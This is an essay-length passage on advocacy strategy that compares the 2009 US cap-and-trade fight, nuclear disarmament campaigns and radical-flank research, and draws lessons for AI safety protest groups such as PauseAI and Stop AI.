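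Kierán Suckling of the Center for Biological Diversity complained that the groups had "sat down with industry when they weren't threatened". That isn't quite fair, because the Supreme Court had confirmed in April 2007 that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate greenhouse gases, and the companies were eager to avoid that. But the groups were negotiating a law that would replace EPA regulation, so a deal would also remove the threat that made the companies willing to negotiate.

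The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans supported it and 44 Democrats did not. That summer, protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted members of Congress at public meetings. Advertisements called the bill "cap and tax" and warned that it would cost families up to $3,100 a year. Like the tobacco bill of 1998, it needed 60 votes in the Senate. Its supporters tried several versions but never got the votes. 1Sky, a coalition of more than 600 local, religious, labour and youth groups, opposed one of the last versions because it took away the EPA's authority. In July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote.

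### Why the climate bill failed

The political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, blames the bill's failure on the Republican Party's turn to the right and a campaign poorly designed to deal with it. She thinks the bargain favored the companies. A company could help draft the bill in USCAP while belonging to a trade association that fought it, and Bartosiewicz and Miley found that many did. The environmental groups had no alternative. Krupp had built his career on deals with business, so he could hardly leave the talks, and the groups kept making concessions.

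They also left the public out. While insiders worked on the details, advertisements promised "green jobs" in general terms. In May 2009 only 24% of Americans told a pollster they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

Skocpol compares this with the campaign for President Obama's health reform, which became law in March 2010. Health Care for America Now spent $47 million, much of it on a national network of unions and community groups. When the health bill seemed doomed that January, the network kept pressing Democrats to pass it. The climate bill had no equivalent. 1Sky had volunteers in 29 states but raised only about $5 million in three years. One of its founders says a funder told her, "I don't believe grassroots make any difference."

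The comparison is useful, but health reform was easier to pass because it needed only Democratic votes. The climate bill needed Republican votes too, because Democrats from coal and oil states would not support it. The health network also had to give up its main demand, a public insurance plan.

In Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*, Eric Pooley of EDF says that USCAP was the biggest reason the bill passed the House. He objects that Skocpol wants to shoot "the horse that pulled hardest". He says the groups always meant to combine inside bargaining with outside pressure, but had too little time to build a movement before the political opportunity passed. Pooley is defending his employer, but he is right that a large movement takes years to build, which is also a reason to have started earlier.

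Joe Romm, another critic, argues in Grist that the decisive mistake was procedural. In March 2009 Reid told Krupp and Duke Energy's chief executive, Jim Rogers, that he might use a budget procedure that needed only 51 votes, and they talked him out of it. Rogers saw the 60-vote requirement as insurance that the bill would suit him. The environmentalists' most important business partner therefore preferred a rule that made the bill much harder to pass. This is some of the best evidence for the theory of a lopsided bargain, though Romm offers his account as an alternative to that theory.

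Reid may not have had the option of passing climate legislation with 51 votes, though. In *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate*, Skocpol answers that more than two dozen Democrats voted in April 2009 to rule out that route. She also rejects the idea that the bill nearly passed.

In Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, David Roberts agrees with most of Skocpol's diagnosis, especially that a passionate minority beats a majority that doesn't care much. But he warns against hindsight. He thinks that without the recession or the 60-vote rule, the bill would have passed and people would now be praising USCAP's strategy.

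A later law is a rough test of these arguments. In August 2022 Democrats used the budget procedure to pass about $370 billion in climate and energy spending, by 51 votes to 50. The law offered subsidies instead of a cap, and two senators had settled its terms in private. Its passage supports Romm's argument about procedure and suggests insiders can still make large deals, though by then the climate movement outside Congress was much bigger. Republicans repealed much of the law in 2025.

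### What the other side could deliver

Bargaining worked best when the other side controlled what it was offering. PG&E owned the dunes and could sell them. Clinton could offer a commission, but he couldn't make three governments punish one another for pollution. Duke Energy could offer its own support, but it didn't control the Republican votes that environmentalists assumed would follow.

The negotiators also left out people who had information or volunteers they needed. Litton could have told the Sierra Club's board what was in the canyon. The American Humane Association identified the main weakness of NAFTA's side agreement before Congress voted. 1Sky had the volunteers that USCAP lacked, but USCAP's members expected 1Sky to support a bill it had not helped write.

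The effect of these divisions on the results is harder to judge. Even a united Sierra Club would probably have failed to stop the Diablo Canyon plant in the 1960s, since the county, the regulators and most of the press wanted it. The split over NAFTA is the most likely to have mattered, because the government could use some environmentalists to answer the others. The climate bill probably failed mainly because of outside opposition. In the two years before Obama took office, oil, gas and electricity companies spent nearly $492 million on lobbying, while environmental groups spent about $35 million. Congressional staff doubted that any amount of public support would have saved the bill.

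Advocates who negotiate with AI companies could also ask what the other side controls. Anthropic can admit outside evaluators or delay its own training, but it can't guarantee that Congress will pass a bill or that its rivals will cooperate, so advocates should not give up much in return for its support for one. They should also check what a company's trade associations are lobbying for. The environmental cases are much less useful for deciding whether to work at an AI company, because Siri and Krupp negotiated from outside the industry and did not work on its power plants.

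## One narrow demand or a whole programme: nuclear disarmament

Campaigners against nuclear weapons have quarrelled more over how much to ask for than over what to concede, the question that divided tobacco and environmental campaigners. Some want one modest demand that most people can accept, such as an end to nuclear tests. Others think such a demand leaves the underlying problem in place, and want a programme that also covers military spending, foreign wars or nuclear power. The movement has tried both approaches since 1957.

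### SANE and the communists

In 1957 Norman Cousins, editor of the magazine Saturday Review, helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. The group wanted to end nuclear tests, which were spreading radioactive fallout. It announced itself that November in a New York Times advertisement, which brought in many members and donations, according to EBSCO's reference article on SANE. Kretschmer, in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements*, counts 130 chapters and 25,000 members by 1958.

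Pacifists who preferred direct action had their own group, the Committee for Non-Violent Action. Meyer explains in *How to Save the World* that SANE and the Committee specialised so that they would compete less, with SANE working through institutions and the Committee outside them.

A narrow demand can attract people who disagree about nearly everything else, and some of SANE's supporters were communists or had been. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Communist Infiltration in the Nuclear Test Ban Movement* (1960) records a hearing, held six days before SANE's rally at Madison Square Garden, on claims that communists had planned the rally. The rally's chief organiser, Henry Abrams, refused to say whether he was a communist, and Cousins dismissed him. *Biggest peace rally in decade in New York* (Light, 1960) reported that the rally still attracted nearly 20,000 people.

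Senator Thomas Dodd then called on SANE to purge itself of communists, and its board barred them from membership. Many New York members thought the board was giving in to a witch-hunt. Nine chairmen of local groups there refused to answer the subcommittee's questions about communist activity. The Harvard Crimson reported that the national committee cancelled the New York groups' charters in November 1960 and set up new ones. The chemist Linus Pauling resigned as a sponsor, and the pacifist Robert Gilmore left the board.

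The people in this quarrel all wanted a test ban but disagreed about who could campaign for one. Cousins had reason to worry, since SANE needed senators' votes and few senators in 1960 would associate with a communist. But SANE lost some of its most active members and encouraged the idea that Dodd could judge who belonged in it.

### CND and the Committee of 100

In January 1958 a British group that wanted to abolish nuclear tests called its sponsors to a meeting at the home of John Collins, a canon of St Paul's Cathedral. According to The Spectator (1963), they chose a more ambitious goal and set up a committee under Collins to campaign for Britain to give up its own nuclear weapons, whatever other countries did. The committee became the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), with the philosopher Bertrand Russell as president.

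By the summer of 1960 Russell had grown tired of legal marches. A young American, Ralph Schoenman, suggested mass civil disobedience, and Russell agreed to lead it through a new Committee of 100. Collins, who favoured conventional campaigning, had reason to dislike the timing as well as the idea, because the Labour Party was about to vote on unilateral disarmament at its October conference. Colleagues talked Russell out of praising direct action at a CND rally in September, but news of the plan leaked, according to CND's history of the episode.

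The conference voted for unilateral disarmament anyway, and Russell resigned as CND's president later that month. McMaster University's *Fused, Fizzing, and Ready to Go Off* notes that he continued to appear at CND events.

In September 1961 police arrested more than 1,300 people at a sit-down in Trafalgar Square, and a court sent Russell, aged 89, to prison for a week. But the Committee struggled to attract many people outside London. Russell left it in January 1963, and it dissolved in 1968. Collins resigned from CND in 1964, complaining about anarchists who wanted "disruption of the body politic".

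Both groups wanted Britain to disarm, so their split is better evidence about tactics than about the size of a demand. It is also hard to blame the split for their failure. Labour reversed its vote in 1961 mainly because its leader, Hugh Gaitskell, had won back several large trade unions. American nuclear submarines came to Holy Loch in Scotland despite protests by both groups. In July 1960, before the Committee existed, the Cabinet had worried about public opposition to the base and hoped for a say in any use of the missiles, which the United States refused.

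### The test-ban treaty of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. SANE had won much of what it asked for, and so had the British campaigners, judged by their demand before the meeting at Collins's house. CND's larger demand made no progress. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and Meyer notes that the number of tests then increased.

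The splits of 1960 didn't prevent a treaty, but how much the movement helped bring one about is less clear. The three governments had been negotiating since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened all of them. But Cousins carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and helped organise the campaign for Senate approval. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave much of the credit to SANE, Pauling and the protest group Women Strike for Peace. The movement probably made a ban more popular and easier to ratify, while the missile crisis had more influence on its timing.

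Even Dodd changed his mind, and in May 1963 he co-sponsored a Senate resolution for a test ban much like the one that followed. SANE's purge probably had little to do with his change of mind. A ban that left out underground tests was easier for a hawk to support because it avoided the long dispute over inspections.

The narrow demand deserves some credit for the treaty. Parents could understand radioactive fallout in milk, and governments could stop it without giving up any weapons. But the narrowness was also a weakness, because many people lost interest once the fallout stopped. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how Americans welcomed the treaty as the start of a process that would eventually free them from the nuclear threat. SANE's membership fell, and it took up the Vietnam War to attract new members and money. Widening the programme also hurt SANE, because members disagreed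 about the war so badly that Cousins and other leaders resigned.

### From a broad coalition to a narrow campaign

In 1977 older American peace groups formed the coalition Mobilization for Survival, hoping to bring in the local activists who were joining the movement. Many of these newcomers worried as much about nearby nuclear power stations as about missiles. They soon outnumbered the peace groups and got more press attention, and the coalition adopted a programme against everything nuclear. Kretschmer says the older groups thought the newcomers had no coherent plan, while the newcomers didn't want conventional politics to hold them back.

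A few years later the two generations had switched positions. The new recruits of the early 1980s mostly feared nuclear war and wanted the movement to make one moderate demand. The older pacifists thought the arms race was a symptom of deeper problems and wanted the movement to address those too. Newcomers evidently want the movement to deal with whatever made them join, whether that means a broader programme or a narrower one.

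The moderate demand came from Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher. Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that in mid-1979 Forsberg proposed that peace groups unite behind two objectives, a nuclear freeze and an end to military intervention abroad. By December, when she spoke to Mobilization for Survival, she had dropped the second. Her audience already supported a halt to American production of nuclear weapons, but she urged them to ask for a halt by both superpowers, which she thought most Americans would support.

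Under her proposal, the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and could negotiate reductions later. The campaign put its headquarters in St. Louis, far from the east-coast peace groups, to stay close to the political mainstream. In WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, one local organiser remembers thinking, "This is something I could talk to my neighbor about."

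In November 1980, 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on a nuclear weapons freeze supported it, including 30 of the 33 that voted for Ronald Reagan, who had promised a military build-up. A broader programme covering foreign policy and military spending would surely have lost many of those voters. In 1982, nine of the ten states that voted on a freeze backed it.

Opinion polls overstated support for the nuclear freeze. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour and 20% against, but when Californians voted on it in November 1982, after a campaign in which both sides advertised, it won by only 52% to 48%.

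### The June 12 Coalition

The movement's largest protest combined the two approaches. The United Nations planned a special session on disarmament for June 1982, and American groups formed the June 12 Coalition to organise a march in New York. Some wanted the march to demand only a freeze. Others saw a rare chance to show the arms race's links to poverty, racism and American intervention abroad.

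The coalition also struggled over how to include more people of colour in its leadership and how to avoid a top-down structure, according to an organiser's account in The Nation, *Why the Spirit of June 12, 1982, Matters*. The organiser thinks the coalition sometimes made the wrong choice.

Patrick Lacefield, who was active in several of the member groups, feared that the coalition was taking on too many issues to achieve anything. He thought it could include groups with differing views on Cuba, abortion or military budgets, provided it didn't campaign on all of those issues at once. According to Pacifica Radio Archives, the march called for a freeze, reductions in nuclear arms and "a Transfer of Funds from the Military to Human Needs". These demands went further than Forsberg's proposal but not nearly as far as some members wanted.

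Estimates of the crowd range from about 700,000 to a million. About 600 groups had organised transport and spread the word. Kretschmer takes the march as evidence that a movement can succeed despite vicious infighting. That is fair, but the march can't show which demand worked better, because supporters of either could join. Many probably came because the Reagan administration had talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. The quarrels were also mostly among the leaders, and some marchers may never have heard of them.

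### Congress passes a freeze

Senators introduced two rival nuclear freeze resolutions in March 1982. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explains that the resolution by Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield called for an immediate freeze. Henry Jackson and John Warner proposed a freeze that would begin only after both sides had made sharp cuts. A senator could therefore vote for the second resolution as "a freeze" and also vote for new American missiles.

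The Progressive, a left-wing magazine, had warned that politicians could easily turn the campaign into ordinary arms control, and blamed the organisers' caution. The House of Representatives' handling of the resolution soon gave this view some support. David Cortright, who ran SANE at the time, recalls that the resolution grew from 16 lines to 152 in 15 months. The final version asked negotiators to decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that the House also voted 221 to 203 to add an amendment under which a freeze would lapse if reductions didn't follow in time.

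The House passed the nonbinding resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, and both sides claimed victory. Within weeks Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile that carried ten warheads. The Senate rejected the resolution.

A broader demand would hardly have done better in that House. But the freeze's simplicity, which helped so much with voters, also made it easier for politicians to endorse a "freeze" without supporting the policy. The campaign could have announced beforehand which changes would make it oppose the bill, though this would have risked getting no bill.

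Cortright still thinks the vote helped, because Reagan fought it so hard that people took it seriously. White House records suggest officials were worried. In 1982 one aide argued that the administration would not succeed in "co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement" unless it adopted the language of a freeze, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war.

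### Decline and merger

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. Maar thinks this took away the freeze movement's momentum, since Reagan could claim to have his own way of ending the nuclear threat. Press coverage of the freeze fell sharply after 1983. The Democrats adopted the freeze proposal for the 1984 election, in which Reagan won 49 states.

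Meyer's more general explanation is that large protests shrink when governments appear to be dealing with the problem, even if they have not solved it. By 1984 Reagan was calling for talks and sounded much less as if he were preparing for nuclear war. If Meyer is right, a concession can be both evidence of the movement's influence and a cause of its decline.

The Freeze Campaign merged with SANE in 1987. The new organisation, SANE/Freeze, later became Peace Action and took on a wider range of issues. The organisation survived, but it no longer had a single demand that ordinary voters were arguing about.

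Some activists had meanwhile chosen even narrower targets than the freeze, such as the MX missile. The government originally planned to build 200 of them and move them around a vast area of Utah and Nevada. Ranchers, Native American communities, taxpayer groups and the Mormon church joined peace groups in opposing the missile. The government dropped the basing plan, and by 1985 Congress had limited the number of missiles to 50. Some disarmament activists had questioned whether a single weapon was worth so much effort. Cortright replies that a movement that takes on a winnable fight gains experience and allies for the next one.

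Activists also targeted nuclear testing. In 1986 the House voted to cut off money for most tests, and activists kept lobbying until 1992, when Congress imposed a nine-month halt and ordered an end to testing after 1996. President George H. W. Bush opposed the measure but signed it, because its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill that included $500 million for a physics project in Texas, his home state. President Clinton then extended the halt.

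By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, which made a test ban much easier to support. But the collapse can't explain the earlier votes in the House, or why supporters had a bill ready when the opportunity came.

### Step by step or a ban

After the Cold War, disarmament advocates divided over whether to keep working for agreements the nuclear powers might sign. Supporters of step-by-step arms control want to limit one kind of weapon or activity at a time. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) decided to campaign for a treaty outlawing nuclear weapons without waiting for the countries that have them. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty that bans making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries took part.

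The ban treaty shows that a demand can be narrow without being moderate. It covers only nuclear weapons, but it requires its members to give up all of them. ICAN hoped to make the weapons shameful before getting rid of them. It drew on earlier treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, which influenced even some countries that refused to sign.

Critics of the treaty included people who wanted fewer nuclear weapons. Arms-control specialists Adam Mount and Richard Nephew warned in 2017 that a badly designed ban could damage the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which keeps most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and subjects them to inspections. Others objected that campaigners could put pressure on Britain or the Netherlands but hardly any on Russia or China. ICAN's supporters answered that the nuclear powers had promised in 1968 to negotiate disarmament and that the "step by step" approach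 had become a way of putting it off.

Supporters of the step-by-step approach can point out that the world now has about 12,000 nuclear weapons, down from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s. But some of that fall would have happened anyway once the Cold War ended. Arms control agreements have also been disappearing. The United States left the treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. In 1999 the US Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, although most nuclear powers have acted for decades as if it were in force.

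The ban treaty took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined. Some pension funds and banks refuse to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons, and ICAN credits the treaty with encouraging them. But no nuclear-armed country has joined the treaty or dismantled a weapon because of it. Step-by-step arms control has a much better record but has little to offer now. The ban therefore probably diverts less effort from useful negotiations than its critics feared.

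### Credit for narrowness and breadth

The best evidence for narrow demands comes from the limit on the MX missile, the 1992 halt to nuclear testing, and the Massachusetts towns that voted for both Reagan and a freeze. In each case, people who would not have supported a whole peace programme supported one part of it. Narrow demands also allowed a broad membership, because a rancher and a pacifist could oppose the same missile without agreeing about Central America.

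Broad programmes get less credit than narrow demands for winning laws, but more for keeping the movement alive. The groups that first published Forsberg's proposal included Quakers and other pacifists who had worked against war for decades. They had offices, mailing lists and experienced organisers when most Americans were not thinking about the bomb. A movement made up only of people who wanted a freeze would have had to start from nothing. Kretschmer also argues that offering many reasons to join brought in far more people than any one issue could. However, Robert Benford's study of the movement found that groups at the moderate and radical extremes were especially prone to splitting.

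Neither approach deserves much of the credit for the end of the Cold War. Wittner argues that the movement pushed Reagan towards negotiation and influenced the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who often met the movement's leaders and took up several of their proposals. Other historians emphasise Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons.

The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles shows how hard it is to separate these causes. An American official told the activist Mary Kaldor that the administration had taken its "zero option", under which neither side would have such missiles, from European protesters' banners. History News Network describes the 1981 offer as a way to undermine the protesters. Six years later Gorbachev accepted a version of it. The protesters supplied a narrow demand that a government could use, but it became a treaty only because the Soviet Union had a very different leader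 by then.

### A pause, a ban or narrower AI rules

A pause in AI development resembles the freeze because it is a single demand that would bind rivals equally and that people can explain to their neighbours. Politicians could also weaken it as they did the freeze, by voting to pause "when and how" the president thinks best. Narrower AI rules, such as incident reporting or access for outside evaluators, are more like the limit on the MX. They are easier to win, but they might satisfy the public while companies go on building more capable models. A ban on superintelligence could end up like the 2017 treaty if the countries building superintelligence did not sign it. The nuclear record supports narrow rules if advocates have decades to add to them, as campaigners against testing did after 1963, but many AI safety advocates doubt they have that long.

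## Do confrontational groups help or harm moderate ones?

Moderate campaigners often fear that the public will blame them for what radicals do. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament kept to legal marches while the Committee of 100 sat down in protest in Trafalgar Square, and many people who read about the arrests probably didn't know that these were separate organisations. Some radicals think they help the moderates. In February 1965, while Martin Luther King was in jail in Selma, Alabama, Malcolm X visited the town and told King's wife that he hadn't come to make her husband's job harder. He thought white people might be more willing to listen to King once they saw the alternative.

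### Contrast and association

Sociologists call the influence of confrontational groups on moderate ones the radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) defines a radical flank as a distinct group whose aims or tactics look more radical than those of other groups in the same movement. The effect is positive if the flank increases support for the moderates and negative if it reduces that support.

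Confrontational groups can help moderate ones by contrast, which is the effect Malcolm X was counting on. A group that asks an AI company for a meeting looks more reasonable beside one that has chained the company's doors shut, even though its request hasn't changed. Confrontational groups can also do harm by association, if people hear about the chained doors, conclude that AI protesters are cranks, and think less of everyone who shares the protesters' worries. Both effects can happen at once, and which is stronger probably depends on how easily people can tell the groups apart and on who explains the difference to them. Moderates have good reason to emphasise the difference, while their opponents would rather deny it.

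### Civil rights, Texas and armed rebels

The sociologist Herbert Haines (1984) studied the outside income of the main civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970. Moderate groups such as the National Urban League received more money as parts of the movement became more radical and riots spread through American cities. Haines concluded that black militants had made moderates more attractive to donors, whereas many people had expected militancy to frighten white donors away.

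That may be right, but the same years brought new civil rights laws, a growing economy and foundations newly interested in black poverty, any of which could have increased donations. Simpson and colleagues add that the moderates' success can come first, because a group that is losing attention to moderates may turn to radical tactics as a last resort.

Holly McCammon, Erin Bergner and Sandra Arch (2015) studied Texas feminists whose limited proposal got a hearing because it looked modest beside a sweeping one. The moderates encouraged the comparison by distancing themselves from the radicals. Texas gave married women control of their own property in 1967, and its voters approved an equal rights amendment in 1972, so the moderates' success evidently didn't prevent the larger reform.

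Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) used a much larger sample, 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government or win independence. They compared campaigns that had an armed group fighting for the same cause with those that did not. The armed groups didn't improve the nonviolent campaigns' chances of success. They also seemed to do some indirect harm, because fewer people joined a nonviolent campaign when there was an armed one, and small campaigns fail more often. Again, the causes are uncertain, since people may take up arms mainly where the government is already too brutal for mass protest. The study also looked at armed rebellion, which is very different from a sit-in at OpenAI.

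### Experiments with invented groups

Experiments can test cause and effect because the researchers decide who hears about the radicals. Simpson and colleagues ran two. In the first, 1,116 Americans read about an invented animal-rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that it blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails on meat lorries and sometimes advocated violence. The researchers separately varied whether the group demanded better conditions on farms or an end to eating animals. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The second experiment repeated this with 1,656 Americans and two climate groups. The radicals in that version damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

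Radical tactics slightly increased support for the moderate groups. Support for the moderate animal-rights group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about radical tactics, against 5.01 among the other participants. In the climate experiment, the figures were 73 and 69 out of 100. Both differences are about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is hard to detect without a large sample. In the animal-rights experiment, support for the radical group itself fell by almost a full point, about four times the moderate group's gain.

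Radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. Some AI safety advocates hope that calling for a total ban will make milder rules look sensible. The experiments give little support to that hope, though they also don't show that extreme demands harm moderates.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method made people more likely to contrast the two groups. Participants read about both within minutes, with the differences set out clearly and no politician telling them that the groups were the same. Outside the study, someone might hear about a riot in March and a petition in June, and remember only that both involved animals.

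*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two similar experiments with different results. Participants read a fake newspaper article about a movement that was entirely peaceful, entirely violent or a mixture. In the first experiment, 485 people in Britain read about protests against a university that was cutting back on meat-free catering. Adding a violent group, whose demonstration injured a security guard, increased support for the peaceful group. In the second, 455 Americans read about opponents of fracking in Utah. The mixture mainly reduced support for the violent group, and support for the peaceful group didn't reliably increase. People who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics than people who didn't.

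The two experiments differed in country, issue and the kind of violence, so there are several possible explanations. According to Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*, a summary of the research, participants in the American experiment read that the two groups had once been united and then split. A shared past, which the two best-known AI protest groups also have, might make it harder for moderates to look like a separate organisation.

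### Just Stop Oil and Last Generation

Real protests are a harder test than invented ones. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent several days disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024), most of them from Social Change Lab, surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group which was not involved in the protest, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The increase tended to come from people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no comparison group of people who missed the news, so something else that week might have caused part of this small rise.

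In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) looked at the group's whole three-year campaign. Its stunts often got more press coverage than an Extinction Rebellion march with hundreds of times as many people. But only 16% of the public viewed it favourably, and only 17 of the 250 people the researchers asked could say with reasonable accuracy that it wanted an end to new oil and gas licences. Public concern about climate change stayed high throughout, so the group's unpopularity doesn't seem to have spread to its cause. Berglund and colleagues think "the jury is still out" on whether the group helped or hurt other climate groups.

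Berglund and colleagues identify one harm to moderates that a survey of Friends of the Earth's popularity would not capture. The government cited Just Stop Oil when it introduced harsher protest laws, and those laws apply to moderates too. Berglund and colleagues are reluctant to blame protesters for their own repression, which is fair, but a moderate group deciding whether to welcome a radical one still has to consider how the government is likely to respond.

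The most detailed recent study comes from Germany, where Last Generation blocked roads while Fridays for Future, the school strike movement, mostly held authorised marches. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge the attitude to Fridays for Future in 2,376 news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. Because attitudes change for many reasons, it compares attitudes after coverage of Last Generation with attitudes after coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

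After 30 days of heavy news coverage of Last Generation, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future than that comparison would predict. Comments from readers of left-leaning outlets did too, but comments from readers of right-leaning outlets became less favourable. Over longer periods the effects mostly disappeared. People who comment on news articles aren't typical readers, but the result is a useful reason not to assume that both sides will react alike, as Republicans and Democrats did in the American experiments. Outside an experiment, conservative readers also see conservative newspapers that treat the moderates and radicals as the same people. Most American safety advocates want support from both parties, so a tactic that wins over one side's readers and annoys the other's is worth less to them than its average effect suggests.

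### PauseAI's rules and Stop AI's blockades

PauseAI began in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023. Volunteers for its American counterpart, PauseAI US, sign an agreement to obey the law and reject violence. At protests, organisers check the signs, turn away any that show blood, and assign someone to make sure nobody blocks the pavement.

In February 2024 PauseAI US held a protest outside OpenAI with Sam Kirchner, who then ran the group No AGI. Kirchner and another activist, Guido Reichstadter, wanted to chain themselves to the company's doors. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, as saying "I kicked them out." The two men founded Stop AI, which wants a permanent worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence and is willing to break the law to get one.

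On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of an OpenAI office in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*, police offered to let them protest from the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer planned to argue necessity, the defence that a person broke the law to prevent a greater harm. The AI researcher Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness. The jury convicted her, and a judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail.

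Just Stop Oil showed that a small group can become famous by being annoying, but Stop AI has so far faced legal consequences without gaining much fame. About 20 supporters came to its press conference before the trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news organisation there. At another press conference after the sentence, which drew a similar crowd, Kaufmyn said Stop AI was already turning from the companies to the city's legislators (Gazetteer SF, *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). That approach is much closer to PauseAI's.

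Others have taken up similar tactics. In August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police removed them, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

### Hunger strikes

In 2025 a few activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. Climate hunger strikers usually address governments, but Transformer notes that these activists addressed the AI companies. Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic and demanded that Amodei meet him, acknowledge that AI could cause human extinction and call for an end to its development. He stopped after 30 days without a reply, saying his body was beginning to shut down.

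A hunger strike inconveniences only the striker, unlike any tactic in the flank experiments, and moderates have been willing to associate with hunger strikers. Michael Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices, went on to organise a march called Stop the AI Race in San Francisco in March 2026. Elmore and Nate Soares of MIRI spoke there. One of the march's demands was that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else does, and Anthropic said a few months later that it would expect to pause under that condition. So a person can use an extreme tactic for a fairly mild demand, while PauseAI politely asks for a worldwide halt.

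### Threats and violence

In November 2025 Stop AI announced that Kirchner had renounced nonviolence and had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money. It expelled him and warned the police and the major AI companies. On 21 November members found his home unlocked and empty. WIRED reported that OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside that day after hearing that he might want to hurt them. Staff who left the building had to take off their badges. Nobody is known to have come to harm, and Kirchner was still missing when Kaufmyn's trial began the following year.

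Stop AI did roughly what a nonviolent group should do in that position, but it still became known mainly for the threat. PauseAI US issued a statement condemning violence and explaining that it had not worked with Stop AI since the split. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* linked the threat to the language people use to warn of extinction.

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had belonged to PauseAI's public chat server for about two years, and some commentators called him a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he had posted 34 messages, attended no events and held no role, and that moderators had once warned him over an ambiguous message. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether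 talking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting after being told it would.

Both groups condemned the attack, but their critics were unimpressed. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter about what she calls AI panic, told Goldman that hearing extinction is imminent can radicalise young, anxious followers, even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping people who want a pause with people who want to destroy technology. He thinks that ignoring those who want a pause can breed resentment and, at the margins, extremism. PauseAI and Stop AI similarly say that organised protest gives frightened people something peaceful to do. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and both groups have an interest in believing it.

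Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes safety advocates condemning the arson attack on a chief executive's house while strangers on Instagram joked about it and offered to pay the suspect's bail. People who cheered the attack do not necessarily support a treaty on AI training.

The flank experiments are not a reason to tolerate violence. Fictional violence made fictional moderate groups slightly more popular, but real petrol bombs kill people, and the experiments leave out nearly all the later consequences. *You can't trust violence*, which an advocate of reducing AI risk wrote after the attack, argues that terrorism would give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. It could also lead them to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make it much harder to achieve public oversight and the international agreement that most of the campaigners want.

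Some moderates have cut ties with colleagues over words alone. The Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' buildings. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

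### The dispute over a mass movement

Anton Leicht argues against building a mass movement partly because of negative flank effects. He thinks popular campaigning exposes reasonable organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". In his view, AI safety's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run movement could ruin both.

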